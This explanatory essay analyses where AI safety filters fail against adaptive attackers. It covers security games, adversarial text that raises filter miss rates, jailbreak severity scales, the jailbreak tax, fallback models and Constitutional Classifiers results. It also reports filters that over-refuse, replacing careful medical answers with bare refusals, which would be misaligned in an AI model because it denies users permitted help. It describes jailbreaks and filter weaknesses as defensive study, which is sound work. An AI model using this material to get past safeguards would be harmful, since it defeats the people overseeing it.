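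## What changes when attackers look for the weakest place?

A company that knows exactly where its filter fails in ordinary traffic can still badly misjudge next month's harm, because attackers look for the failures. Suppose the invented assistant's filter catches every harmful pathogen request except those in one unusual format, which account for 1 in 1,000. At 10 harmful pathogen requests a week, it misses about one every two years. If each miss causes 1,000 points of harm, that averages 10 points a week. If the filter also misses four harmful software requests a week, at 10 points each, they cause 40 points of harm a week, so the team would sensibly work on software first. But if someone posts the unusual format on a forum and all ten people sending pathogen requests use it, the harm from those requests rises to 10,000 points a week, even though the filter hasn't changed.

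Cost-weighted thresholds have the same weakness because they depend on the probability that a request is harmful, which a team estimates from past traffic. An adaptive attacker, who studies the defense and aims for its weakest place, can change that probability. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005) gives an example from port security, where US customs screened containers in advance at ports that shipped 80 percent of the containers entering the country. The screening might help a great deal if attackers kept using those ports, but not at all if they switched to others.

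### Committing first

Researchers model this problem with Stackelberg security games. In these games, a defender with limited resources commits to a plan for protecting several targets, and an attacker observes the plan and attacks one target (Kim, Choo and colleagues, *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, 2026). The plan can be random, in which case the attacker knows how likely each target is to be protected, but not which ones are protected at a given time.

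Suppose a defender has two targets, worth 10 and 2, and can protect only one of them. For example, a reviewer might be able to check every request in one subject but not in both. An attack on a protected target fails, and the attacker gains whatever the defender loses. If the defender protects the first target with probability *c* and the second with probability 1 − *c*, the attacker gains an average of 10(1 − *c*) by attacking the first and 2*c* by attacking the second.

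| Protection (first, second) | Gain from first | Gain from second | Attacker's best gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/2 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 5/6, 1/6 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 |

The last plan comes from setting 10(1 − c) equal to 2c. It is the best plan because moving protection from either target would make that target worth more than 1.67 to an attacker.

Relying on past attacks can lead to a much worse plan. Suppose 90 percent of last year's attacks were on the second target and 10 percent on the first. If that pattern continued, protecting only the second target would limit the average loss to 0.1 × 10 = 1, which is less than 1.67. But attackers who notice that the first target is unprotected will gain 10 every time.

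The same method works for more targets. The defender pushes the attacker's best gain, *w*, as low as the budget allows. A target worth *v* gets protection with probability 1 − w/v if *v* is greater than *w*, and none otherwise. In this example, a third target worth 1 would get no protection, since even a certain success there would gain the attacker less than 1.67.

### Attractive to attackers, harmless to others

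Attackers may not want what defenders most want to protect. In Bier's model, an attack on target *i* succeeds with probability pᵢ. If it succeeds, the attacker gains aᵢ and the defender loses dᵢ. The attacker chooses the target with the highest aᵢpᵢ, regardless of dᵢ.

Suppose a filter misses 30 percent of attacks on one subject, and the team can't lower that rate. The team can choose how strictly to filter a second subject, where a miss does little harm.

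| | Attacker's gain | Defender's loss | Miss rate | Average gain | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First subject | 10 | 10 | 30% | 3 | 3 |
| Second subject, loose filter | 6 | 0.5 | 60% | 3.6 | 0.3 |
| Second subject, strict filter | 6 | 0.5 | 40% | 2.4 | 0.2 |

With the loose filter, attackers choose the second subject and do 0.3 points of harm per attack, but the strict filter makes them switch to the first, where they do 3 points. By making one subject safer, perhaps without giving anything up, the team has increased the harm per attack tenfold. Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007) proved, in a paper also called *Choosing What to Protect*, that a defender can prefer to leave a target more vulnerable even if making it safer is free. Bier adds that occasional small or moderate attacks may be a sign that a defense is working.

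In this model, the best place for a failure is one that attackers want to reach but where they can do little harm. A harmless failure that is useless to attackers won't draw them away from other targets. A rude poem may satisfy someone who wants to show that they can beat a chatbot, but not someone who wants to grow a pathogen. If the attacker wants the harm itself, no failure can be both attractive and harmless, so the defender has to return to equalizing gains. Bier's model treats attackers' preferences as uncertain because defenders often don't know which kind of attacker they face.

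The model also assumes that each attacker attacks only once, perhaps because the attempt uses up their resources or gets them caught. But a chatbot user who gets the rude poem can then ask about pathogens, so deflection works much better if the first success leads the company to investigate or close the account.

A defense may also divert attacks to somebody else. Bier suggests that security measures at the US Postal Service may have moved some risk to private carriers such as Federal Express. A company that makes its chatbot harder to misuse could likewise send attackers to a competitor, but in its own records it would see only that attacks had fallen.

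### Checkpoints at Los Angeles airport

In August 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport began using ARMOR (Assistant for Randomized Monitoring Over Routes), software based on a security game, to choose where to put vehicle checkpoints and later which terminals to patrol with dogs. *AI for Social Impact* (2020) describes it as the first known deployed use of game theory for operational security. Before ARMOR, anyone who watched for long enough could predict the next checkpoint, because police set up one a day in a fixed, repeating order (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems*, 2010).

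ARMOR's plans were random but favored important targets. *Deployed ARMOR Protection* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2008) illustrates this with two important roads, one minor road and two checkpoints. A likely plan covers both important roads 70 percent of the time and the other two pairs of roads 15 percent each, so each important road has a checkpoint 85 percent of the time and the minor road 30 percent. Airport safety experts supplied the payoffs. The attacker's gains did not simply equal the defender's losses, because even a captured attacker might benefit from publicity.

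The evaluations covered some parts of the system much better than others. In calculations using the model's own payoffs, three dog teams following ARMOR's schedule did better than six teams assigned to terminals with equal probability. This shows that weighting the targets helps if the payoffs are right, but the calculations can't test whether they are. Taylor and colleagues report that quadrupling the police's losses from successful attacks barely changed the checkpoint plans, but warn that other changes to the payoffs could alter the plans completely.

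Laboratory subjects played a game about pirates guarding treasure and were paid according to how well they attacked. ARMOR's schedules beat equal-probability schedules whether the subjects knew nothing about the defense or knew the whole plan. This supports the model's assumptions about behavior, although paid volunteers may not plan like terrorists.

The field evidence is weaker. In January 2009, seven stops at ARMOR checkpoints turned up firearms and led to five arrests. But a larger budget had let police run several checkpoints instead of one, which could have turned up more weapons under any schedule. Nobody knew how many weapons got past. Pita and colleagues acknowledge that the arrests were not a controlled experiment, and Taylor and colleagues point out that switching the system off on some days for comparison would be impractical and possibly unethical. Measuring deterrence would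 mean counting attacks that never happened. The police used ARMOR for ten years, which suggests they found it useful, but there is no good estimate of how much harm it prevented.

Kim and colleagues propose similar games for AI safety. A company could use one to divide its reviewers between coding, where errors may be frequent but mild, and medicine, where they may be rarer and worse. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to estimate the payoffs and to use records of jailbreaks to learn how attackers choose their targets.

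Random protection also works less well in a chatbot because a blocked user can often just try again, whereas an airport attacker who meets a checkpoint may go to prison. If a filter independently checks each request with a probability of 5/6, someone who sends a harmful request 20 times has a 97 percent chance of getting at least one past it. Bier's analysis of attackers' costs suggests penalizing each failed attempt, for example by closing accounts.

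### A guarantee that holds until someone attacks

Attackers can also undermine a filter whose error rate a team has measured correctly. Ray's certificate, for example, holds only if future harmful requests resemble the sample used to set the threshold. Ray then considers an attacker who knows the filter's scoring method and threshold, and who can change a limited amount of the text the filter reads without changing the harmful action.

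Let δ be the certified cap on the probability that a task goes wrong, *H* the number of steps in the task, and η the largest increase in the miss rate that such changes can cause at any threshold. Ray proves that

P(unsafe task) ≤ δ + H · η

With a cap of 5 percent and 20 steps, an attacker who can raise the miss rate by 1 percentage point raises the limit to 25 percent. A 5-point increase pushes the limit above 100 percent, so the formula no longer guarantees anything. The true risk may be lower, since the formula gives only an upper limit.

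A team that knows η can restore the guarantee by calibrating each step to δ/H − η instead of δ/H, but the filter will then block more harmless requests. Suppose a team using Ray's synthetic filter wants to miss at most 1 percent of harmful requests in a single decision, and attackers can add 0.9 percentage points to the miss rate. The team has to calibrate to 0.1 percent, which increases wrongful blocks from 43 to 72 percent of harmless requests. If η is at least δ/H, this adjustment is impossible.

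Ray's experiment suggests that η can be far too large. He added the same short text, chosen in advance, to 35 malicious goals and tested 11 filters at a threshold of 0.5. The miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the filters. An attacker who tailored the addition to each filter could probably do more damage. Ray tested only one threshold, though, and doesn't claim that the experiment rules out a robust setting at another.

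### Why logs from an unguarded system mislead

A filter also changes what people and agents try next. Ray illustrates this with two imaginary agents that each propose two actions. Each agent's first action is harmful with probability *q*, and the filter's score does not indicate whether it is harmful. If the filter allows the first action, the second is always harmless. The two agents therefore produce identical logs when there is no filter.

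Agents A and B differ only after a block. Agent A then proposes something harmless, while agent B proposes another harmful action with probability *p*. To avoid every miss, the filter must block both agents' first actions and agent B's second, but it can let agent A continue after the first block. The expected number of wrongful blocks is 1 − *q* for agent A and (1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*) for agent B. If *q* is 0.1 and *p* is 0.5, these are 0.9 and 1.4. A company cannot tell from the unfiltered logs and the filter's scores which agent it has.

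Ray also ran a real agent through 949 test episodes without a filter and with each of two filters.

| | No filter | Light filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of actions blocked | 0% | 12% | 78% |
| Attacks that succeeded | 4.7% | 3.2% | 0.4% |
| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 24.3% | 18.0% |

The strict filter clearly reduced attacks, but the agent completed considerably less work. The light filter's effect was too small to distinguish from chance. In a separate comparison of 389 tasks, the light filter stopped 29 attacks that had succeeded without it, but another 22 succeeded only when it was on. For the strict filter, the figures were 34 and 5. Ray attributes the new successes to how the agent responded to being blocked, though some could be chance differences between runs. A team that only replayed the unfiltered logs through the light filter would have counted the 29 stopped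 attacks but missed the 22 new ones.

The same problem probably affects filters for human users. People who have never encountered a filter have little reason to disguise a harmful request, so logs that predate the filter tend to contain the requests that are easiest to catch. Ray recommends that anyone testing a filter for agents rerun the same tasks with the filter on and disclose whether the agent can tell that an action was blocked.

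### Should the weak place be secret?

Hiding failures seems a natural response to attackers who look for them. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, accept that this intuition is technically correct, because a well-protected system may be harder to attack if nobody knows how it works. The attacker in Ray's theorem knows the scoring method and the threshold, and hiding both would at least slow the search. Some defenses depend on secrecy. Bier mentions honeypots, worthless computers that look valuable, which stop working once attackers can recognize them. Attackers can also learn what is valuable from what a defender protects.

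In the games above, though, hiding the overall plan helps surprisingly little. The 5/6 and 1/6 split is the best plan whether the attacker knows the probabilities or has to work them out. Only the day's random choice has to stay secret. Bier makes a similar point about air marshals, who are too few to protect every flight and so are more effective if nobody knows which flights they are on. ARMOR appeared on television and in *Newsweek*, and Taylor and colleagues argue that the publicity didn't make it less effective.

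Making the miss rates public can even help the defender. In the example with two subjects, attackers choose the nearly harmless one only because they know the filter on the other is stricter. If they knew neither miss rate and assumed the two were equal, they would choose the subject worth 10, and the average loss would rise from 0.3 to 3.

Defenders often don't know how much attackers can observe. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) calls the resulting choice of plan "the defender's dilemma", since the best plan against an attacker who can see the defense isn't always the best against one who can't. The security community has traditionally assumed that attackers know the defense. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtained the system, and Claude Shannon later stated the assumption as "The enemy knows the system being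 used".

Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, give this tradition a formal argument. In their model, well-meaning and malicious hackers each choose a system to search for flaws. Examining an open system costs nothing, and examining a closed one costs *k*. The first to find a flaw gains *V*, which tends to be larger for malicious hackers because they can sell or exploit it. In the simplest version, a hacker prefers the closed system if

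V × (chance of winning there − chance of winning at the open system) > k

Suppose *k* is 2 and competition is lighter at the closed system, so that a hacker's chance of winning is 0.3 higher there. A malicious hacker with *V* = 10 expects to gain 3 more from the closed system, which exceeds *k*, and so chooses it. A well-meaning hacker with *V* = 4 expects to gain only 1.2 more and stays with the open system. Secrecy here discourages hackers who would report the flaw more than those who would exploit it.

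Park and Park prove that, with enough hackers, a malicious hacker is more likely to be the first to find the flaw in a closed system than in an open one. The number of hackers matters because nobody may examine a closed system. If many people might examine it but on average only one does, there is about a 37 percent chance that nobody will. With an average of five, the chance is below 1 percent. The argument for openness is therefore stronger for a popular chatbot than for a company's internal tool. The argument also requires that at least some well-meaning hackers can examine open systems at no cost and, in the two-hacker version, that a malicious hacker's reward is at least twice the cost of examining the closed system.

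A more serious problem for filters is the assumption that someone repairs the flaws that well-meaning hackers report. A team that has accepted a failure as unavoidable may have nothing to repair, and publishing the failure could then help only attackers. Outside testers are still valuable because they can discover that the failure isn't where the team thinks it is. For example, a team may believe that its filter fails only on questions about lock-picking, when attackers can get answers about nerve gas just as easily.

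Testers don't have to publish everything at once. Under coordinated disclosure, which Hall and colleagues describe as accepted practice in computer security, a researcher reports a flaw privately and publishes it after the company has had time to fix it. A company could likewise keep wording that gets past its filter private until it has had time to fix the filter, while publishing the filter's miss rate for each subject. Whatever the law requires it to disclose, the company can test its plan by calculating the harm that would result if attackers knew those rates.

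## What makes a failure low-harm, and can designers make it so?

That calculation requires an estimate of severity, the harm a miss adds to what the person could have done anyway. If a successful attack would do *H* points of harm, then

severity = (chance of success with the answer − chance without it) × *H*

Suppose someone trying to grow a pathogen has a 10 percent chance of success, and success would do 1 million points of harm. An answer that sounds alarming but only repeats an encyclopedia leaves the chance at 10 percent, so its severity is zero. A dull answer that explains why a culture keeps dying might raise the chance to 10.1 percent, which adds 1,000 points of expected harm. A filter trained on alarming language would probably block the first answer and allow the second.

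Anthropic applies this idea to software flaws in its policy for Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026. The filters are meant to block Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find. If other models can find a flaw too, Anthropic would rather let Fable 5 find and fix it. The same request ("check this code for security problems") can be of either kind, depending on how well hidden the flaw is, so a filter that reads only the request cannot reliably tell which kind it is.

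A weakness of the definition is that people don't always do what they could. Someone in a crisis may act on an answer that is easy to find elsewhere but that they would never have looked for. Public availability is therefore a weaker excuse for giving them the information than for giving it to a determined attacker, who will find it anyway.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which rates jailbreaks that get a model to help with cyberattacks. Anthropic developed the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, a shared standard would help developers decide which jailbreaks to address first and describe the risk to governments consistently.

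The scale has four criteria.

| Criterion | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Existing tools can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many different tasks |
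| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a finder who keeps it confidential | Already public |

The total number of points determines the level, which can be CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is supposed to be several times as serious as the one below, so adding points works somewhat like multiplying risks. If each point tripled the risk, two extra points would make it nine times as high.

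If a jailbreak's capability gain is zero, scoring stops and it gets CJS-0. Without this rule, a harmless trick could score high by being widely known and easy to use. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's examples. A prompt that gets a model to produce a database attack found in common tutorials rates CJS-0, and a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behavior across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4.

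Adding the scores also makes the criteria interchangeable. A secret technique that finds one devastating flaw might score four points for capability gain and none for anything else. A mediocre trick could reach the same total with one point on each criterion. Anthropic partly corrects for this by letting graders raise the calculated level but not lower it. They can raise it, for example, when a single output is dangerous enough on its own or when no fix is likely soon.

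Only capability gain corresponds to severity as defined above. The other three criteria describe how many attackers are likely to benefit and how soon. Both matter to a company deciding what to fix first, but a team choosing where its filter should fail needs to keep them apart. A narrow, secret jailbreak can quickly become widely known without any change in how much a single answer helps an attacker.

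### A baseline that moves

Anthropic's worked example uses Log4Shell, a flaw made public in December 2021 that affected very widely used logging software. Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could have found the flaw that month, so a jailbreak that made a model find it then would have given a substantial capability gain. If the same jailbreak produces the same result today, the gain is zero and the level is CJS-0, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

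A severity rating therefore goes out of date. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, warns that a capability that is advanced today may become commonplace later. This change can happen within months. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, September 2026) examined an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI that can build complete software attacks by itself. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also rated GLM-5.3 highly for cyber capability. If graders count this model among an attacker's existing tools, some jailbreaks of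 better-protected models give the attacker much less than they did in August.

Scoring a leak's severity against everything already available to attackers is arithmetically correct, but companies could abuse it. Suppose two companies' models leak the same attack instructions. Each company can truthfully say that its leak added nothing, since attackers could have used the other model, even though closing both leaks would prevent the harm. The score doesn't reflect this, and it makes a company's leak look less severe when its competitors are careless. A sensible precaution would be to calculate the score a second time, assuming the competitor fixes its model.

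### Who does the grading?

In their August 2026 essay *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that developers grade the jailbreaks of their own models, often by rules that outsiders can't read. A developer that boasts of withstanding outside tests has a reason to understate a successful attack. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several developers, and reports that the developers listen to its findings but dispute their severity. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have their own interest in the matter, since they find and report jailbreaks, but the developers' conflict of interest exists regardless of who points it out.

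Anthropic called the jailbreak that led to the CJS scale "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", while US officials considered it serious enough to restrict access to the model. The Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, wrote in June that the jailbreak's exact severity was still in dispute (CNAS, 2026).

Making the calculated score a floor gives limited protection against a lenient grader. The grader has to judge capability gain before any floor applies, and can avoid the floor by scoring that gain as zero. This judgment is the hardest for an outsider to check because it requires comparing the model's output with everything an attacker could already get.

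Barton-Cooper and Gleave nevertheless support the scale, and want other developers to adopt it and extend it to other dangers. They propose that developers publish their grading rules in enough detail for an expert to apply them, and let researchers appeal to an independent assessor. A company could overrule the assessor only if its leadership signed off, and the overrides would appear in published statistics. Later, a third party would take over the grading, much as the CERT Coordination Center has handled reports of software flaws since 1988. An independent grader would need access to the full jailbreak, which would make it harder to keep secret, but that seems a small sacrifice for a score that outsiders can believe.

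The industry has moved toward shared grading, but it is unclear whether that grading is becoming more independent. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum proposed a framework that rates jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to launch a safety standards body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Grading with competitors may stop one company from scoring its own failures too leniently, but all of the companies benefit if everyone's scores are low.

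Outside testers don't need the developer's cooperation to measure how easily a defense fails. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak each of four models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost less than $300 to jailbreak, while Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. These estimates don't measure how much harm the resulting answers would add.

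The four criteria also leave out what the jailbroken model is connected to, as Resilient Cyber's security newsletter article *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* points out. Even a perfectly neutral grader would not fix this. The same technique is far worse against an agent that controls a company's servers than against a customer service chatbot. CVSS, which the security industry uses to score software flaws from 0 to 10, has the same gap in its base scores. The article cites research that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone is no better than choosing at random, and predicts that most organizations won't add the missing context themselves.

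Other scales leave out the baseline altogether. 0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for AI models, rates jailbreaks from 0 to 10 with the formula in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*:

score = 10 × (0.25 · vendors + 0.15 · models + 0.3 · subjects + 0.3 · output)

The first three terms are the shares of vendors, models and subjects on which the jailbreak works, and the last rates the output. Up to 7 of the 10 points therefore come from breadth, and none depend on what an attacker could already do. A jailbreak that got every chatbot to recite tutorials could score at least 7 here and CJS-0 on Anthropic's scale. This scoring may suit a bounty program meant to find weaknesses in safeguards, but it wouldn't help a team decide which misses it can tolerate.

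### Judging the answer instead of the request

Once a team can estimate severity, it can try to reduce it, for example by training the model so that even its mistakes contain less that is useful to an attacker. OpenAI did this with GPT-5 in August 2025. It had trained earlier models to either comply fully or refuse, depending on how they judged the request. It trained GPT-5 to give the most helpful answer that OpenAI's safety policy allows. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes this approach.

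During training, each answer's reward is its helpfulness score multiplied by its safety score, and more serious violations lower the safety score further. Suppose someone asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework, and each answer is scored from 0 to 1 (the numbers here are invented). An exact recipe might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. An answer that explains the general principle and refers the person to a licensed professional might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6, so the model learns to give that answer. The designers don't have to decide whether the person is a hobbyist or a bomber, because the same answer is acceptable for both.

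Yuan and colleagues compared GPT-5 with o3, an earlier OpenAI model trained to refuse, and two experimental models that differed only in this part of their training. In both comparisons, the unsafe answers from the model with the new training were less severe on average. A lower average doesn't always mean less severe harm. A model with 30 unsafe answers, 6 of them severe, has a lower average than one with 10 unsafe answers, 5 of them severe, but it does more severe harm. That doesn't seem to have happened here, since Yuan and colleagues also found that safety improved overall, especially for questions with both innocent and harmful uses.

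The result is encouraging, but OpenAI graded its own models. Its grades, like Microsoft's and *BingoGuard*'s, also rate the text of an answer rather than the harm it adds. An attacker may be able to collect several general answers and work out the missing details.

Filters can also judge the answer rather than the request. OutGuard, the filter in *Safe Responses Matter* (Li and Zhan, 2026), reads the internal states of an image-and-text model as the model forms its answer. Li and Zhan trained it to accept ordinary answers, refusals and warnings, and to flag only answers that give harmful help. They report that it protects about as well as filters that judge the request and blocks far fewer harmless answers. OutGuard requires access to the model's internals, so a customer who rents a model from another company couldn't use it.

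### A filter that made refusals worse

In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (June 2026), Li, Sun and colleagues tested the effect of a filter that judges only the request. They wrote a benchmark of 1,100 dangerous medical questions about subjects such as poisoning, overdoses and drug interactions, and put them to models with and without the filter, a small version of Llama Guard 3. GPT-5-mini marked which answers contained anything unsafe and scored safe helpfulness, which is high when an answer withholds dangerous details but still gives appropriate medical guidance.

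| Model | Unsafe answers, no filter | Unsafe answers, filter | Safe helpfulness, no filter | Safe helpfulness, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 0.1% | 96.2 | 1.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 38.9% | 0.1% | 65.3 | 1.3 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 61.8% | 0.1% | 37.6 | 1.3 |

Llama-3.1-8B was already handling these questions well. Across 1,100 questions, the filter prevented about 16 unsafe answers and replaced roughly 1,000 careful responses with a standard refusal. When someone asks about an overdose, urging them to get emergency help may prevent a death that a bare refusal might not. OpenAI's moderation filter blocked 46 percent of the questions, mostly ones the model would have answered safely. It lowered safe helpfulness to 50.8 and left the share of unsafe answers at 1.6 percent.

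The Llama Guard filter looks worthwhile for Mistral-7B, where it prevented more than 400 unsafe answers, and for OpenBioLLM-8B, where it prevented more than 600. A filter's value thus depends on how the model behind it would have responded, which a test of the filter alone doesn't show.

The fall to 1.3 probably overstates the permanent loss of helpfulness. The score is low because the standard refusal contains no guidance, though Li and colleagues call this a limitation of filtering the input. A company could add an emergency number to the message, or tell the model to decline and explain why. The helpfulness scores are also less certain because Li and colleagues checked the judging model against human reviewers only on whether answers were unsafe or gave usable instructions.

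### Sending the request to a weaker model

Fallback is another alternative to a bare refusal. When the filter flags a request, the system passes it to a less capable model, which answers under its own safeguards. Anthropic uses fallback with Fable 5. The Resilient Cyber article gives a first-hand example, in which a request to find research on jailbreaks triggered the filter and the system switched to Claude Opus 4.8. The request was harmless, so the block was wrong, but the user could carry on with a somewhat weaker assistant.

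Fallback sends flagged requests to a weaker model, so an attacker whose request is flagged gets only what that model can provide. If anyone can already use that model directly, the attacker gains almost nothing, and the severity is close to zero by definition. But a harmful request that the filter fails to flag still gets the stronger model's full answer.

The indirect effect on misses may matter more. Because a wrongful block does less harm when the person still gets an answer, the team can afford to flag more requests. In the earlier cost rule, a miss cost 19 points and a refusal of a harmless request cost 1, so the filter acted at a probability of 5 percent. Suppose sending a harmless request to the weaker model costs only 0.2 points, and sending a harmful one there does 1 point of harm. With *p* as the probability that a request is harmful, the expected costs are:

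| Response | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Pass to the strong model | 19*p* |
| Send to the weaker model | *p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) |
| Refuse | 1 − *p* |

The best policy is to pass requests with less than about a 1.1 percent probability of being harmful, refuse those above about 44 percent, and send the rest to the weaker model. Requests between 1.1 and 5 percent, which the filter used to pass, now go to the weaker model, so fewer harmful ones reach the strong model.

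The benefit depends on the gap between the two models. If the weaker model is nearly as capable, an attacker loses little by being switched to it, and if it is much worse, honest users lose nearly as much as they would from a refusal. They may lose more if they don't notice the switch and rely on bad medical advice. Attackers can also divide a task, getting most steps from the weaker model and asking the stronger one, in innocent terms, only about the hardest step. When the company replaces its fallback model with a newer one, it raises the limit on the help an attacker can get from it, whether or not anyone has reconsidered the risk.

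### Limiting what an agent can do

Much of the harm an agent can do comes from its actions, which designers can restrict directly. Under the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder listed in 1975, a program should have only the permissions its job requires, which limits the damage from an accident or error. Suppose a customer service agent can issue refunds, but the payment system rejects any refund above $50 and any after the twentieth in a day. An attacker who fools the agent completely can take at most $1,000 a day, no matter how often the filter misses.

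The limit holds because an ordinary program enforces it, and an attacker cannot change what that program does by wording a request differently. Resilient Cyber argues for hard boundaries like this because filters for agents only make bad actions less likely. Other hard boundaries include giving an agent read-only access to a database, running its code on a machine without an internet connection, and requiring a person's approval before it sends messages outside the company.

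Such limits make an agent less useful. A customer owed $60 has to wait for a person, and an agent that can't change a database can't repair it. Designers also have to consider combinations of permissions, since an agent that can read private files and send email can leak the files even if each permission seems harmless on its own. Limits on tools also don't help when a chatbot's answer is itself dangerous. If the chatbot explains how to grow a pathogen, the user carries out the remaining steps themselves.

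### When a jailbreak spoils the answer

Some of the reduction in severity may come free, because breaking a safeguard can make the model's answer worse. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this loss in *The Jailbreak Tax*. It is hard to grade bomb instructions for accuracy, so they made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, mostly in mathematics and biology. They then used jailbreaks to get past the refusals and checked the answers. The tax is

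(normal accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / normal accuracy

Eight jailbreaks consistently reduced models' accuracy across five sets of questions, by 92 percent in the worst case. At that rate, a model that normally solves 90 percent of problems would solve about 7 percent. The loss varied widely by method, even among jailbreaks that got past refusals about equally often. Counting successful jailbreaks can therefore greatly overstate their harm.

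Those tests used models from 2024. Jailbreaking reduced the quality of answers from more capable versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 at least as much as from less capable ones, which might suggest that the effect would persist in newer models. Reports on newer models are less reassuring. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent xAI a jailbreak that had produced what he describes as clear, step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. In the medical benchmark, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave unsafe answers to between 4 and 9 percent of the questions, and about three quarters of those answers contained instructions concrete enough to act on. Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious attackers can do, which would be surprising if bypassing those safeguards ruined the output.

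None of these reports measures how much a jailbreak degrades a model's answers, because none compares a jailbroken model with an unrestricted one on the same tasks. Detailed instructions can also be wrong. But the reports give a company little reason to assume that a broken safeguard will leave attackers with a useless answer.

Attackers can also avoid much of the tax by choosing whichever jailbreak spoils the answer least, so the average across eight methods is a poor guide to the one they'll use. They can also retry. If a jailbroken model is right 20 percent of the time and its errors are independent, ten attempts have an 89 percent chance of including at least one correct answer. Someone who can test each answer in seconds, such as by attacking a copy of a website, is then nearly as well off as with a reliable model. Retrying helps much less with a pathogen, because each test may take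 weeks and require special equipment.

Even if the jailbreak tax stays constant, the potential harm grows as models improve. If a jailbreak halves accuracy, a model that normally solves 40 percent of dangerous tasks would solve 20 percent. A successor that normally solves 90 percent would still solve 45 percent, more than the older model could without safeguards.

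## What happened when companies chose where their safeguards would fail?

As models improve, a company has more reason to decide in advance which mistakes its filter should make. Anthropic and Meta have publicly made opposite choices. Anthropic blocked many harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones would reach Claude Fable 5. Meta stopped searching for minor violations on its social networks so that it would take down fewer harmless posts.

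### What Anthropic's earlier filters cost

Anthropic had measured this kind of trade-off before it built Fable 5. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described filters trained from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what to permit and block. The rules permit explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but not purifying restricted chemicals. A language model writes example requests and answers from these rules, and the filters learn from the examples. One filter reads the user's request, and another reads the answer as the model produces it and can stop it partway.

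Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the first version and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. After more than 3,000 hours, nobody had gotten it to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. But this version refused far more requests than later ones did. A second version, aimed at chemical weapons, refused over 95 percent of unfamiliar jailbreak attempts in automated tests, compared with 14 percent without filters. It raised the refusal rate in real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7 percent more computation. The 3,000 hours of attacks did not test this second version.

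A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a successor had a refusal rate of 0.05 percent. A probe, which checks the model's internal states and uses very little compute, monitors every exchange and sends about 5.5 percent to a larger classifier that evaluates the request and answer together. For a month, the team ran this system in shadow mode on real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5, recording what it would have blocked without blocking anything.

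A table comparing four systems in the same paper suggests a much smaller reduction than the almost 90 percent implied by the drop from 0.38 to 0.05 percent. A serious breach here is an attack that gets answers to more than five of the test questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computation, compared with the oldest | Serious breaches per million attempts | Real requests refused |
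|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for request and answer | 100% | 19 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads both | 150% | 9 | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then a larger one | 27.8% | 9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger filter | 3.5% | 5 | 0.050% |

On these figures, refusals fell by about a third from the oldest system to the newest, though the newest refuses slightly more than the two before it. Computation fell more than refusals did.

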